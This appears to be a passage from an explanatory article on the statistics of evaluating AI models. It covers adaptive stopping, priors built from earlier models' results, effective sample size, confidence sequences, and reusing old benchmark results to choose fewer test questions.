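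Even with the safeguard, 910 trials is about three times the 298 in the pass rule. Adaptive stopping saves the most trials when the original budget was much larger than the question required. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a post introducing the tool, says that leaner designs may save less. It also recommends trying the tool on completed tests before letting it stop a live one. A predecessor's results are well suited to this, because they are used to check the stopping rule and not as evidence about the successor.

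An evaluator can also use the tool to borrow in the ordinary sense, by centring its prior on an earlier result. Pilditch estimates that 10 to 20 questions will override a wrong centre when performance is moderate. The same prior is much stronger at a 1% failure rate. Ignoring differences between questions, its default spread of 1.5 on the log-odds scale is then equivalent to about 45 trials by its curvature at the centre and 136 by ELIR. Calculating an ESS is useful here because it shows the evaluator that a seemingly harmless setting has a substantial influence.

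Stopping when the results look good changes the long-run error rates, although the posterior remains valid for anyone who accepts the prior. If an evaluator checked the 95% rule after every trial and could continue forever, a model that fails exactly 1% of the time would be certain to pass eventually. Hsu and Shekhar make the same point about ordinary confidence intervals, which are valid only if the number of trials is fixed in advance. They instead use confidence sequences, which are wide enough to have, say, a 95% probability of containing the true value throughout the test, so an evaluator can stop at any time without losing the guarantee.

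Old results can also shorten a test by guiding the choice of questions. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès used results from about 2,200 older models to choose questions for 2,200 newer ones. On one benchmark, 1,500 questions chosen this way gave an interval as narrow as 7,515 random questions would have given, so they call 7,515 the effective sample size. This effective sample size does justify asking fewer questions, because it comes from the variance of an estimate based on the new model's own answers. If the old results predict those answers poorly, the interval gets wider but stays valid.

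The gain depends on having many results from earlier models. It was modest when only 0.1% of the old results were available, and at most 1.32 times when none came from the benchmark in question. The guarantee also covers only the average over a fixed set of questions, and it relies on a normal approximation that becomes unreliable when a test produces few or no failures. To certify a failure rate of at most 1% on attacks drawn from a wider population, an evaluator would still need new prompts and an exact calculation.
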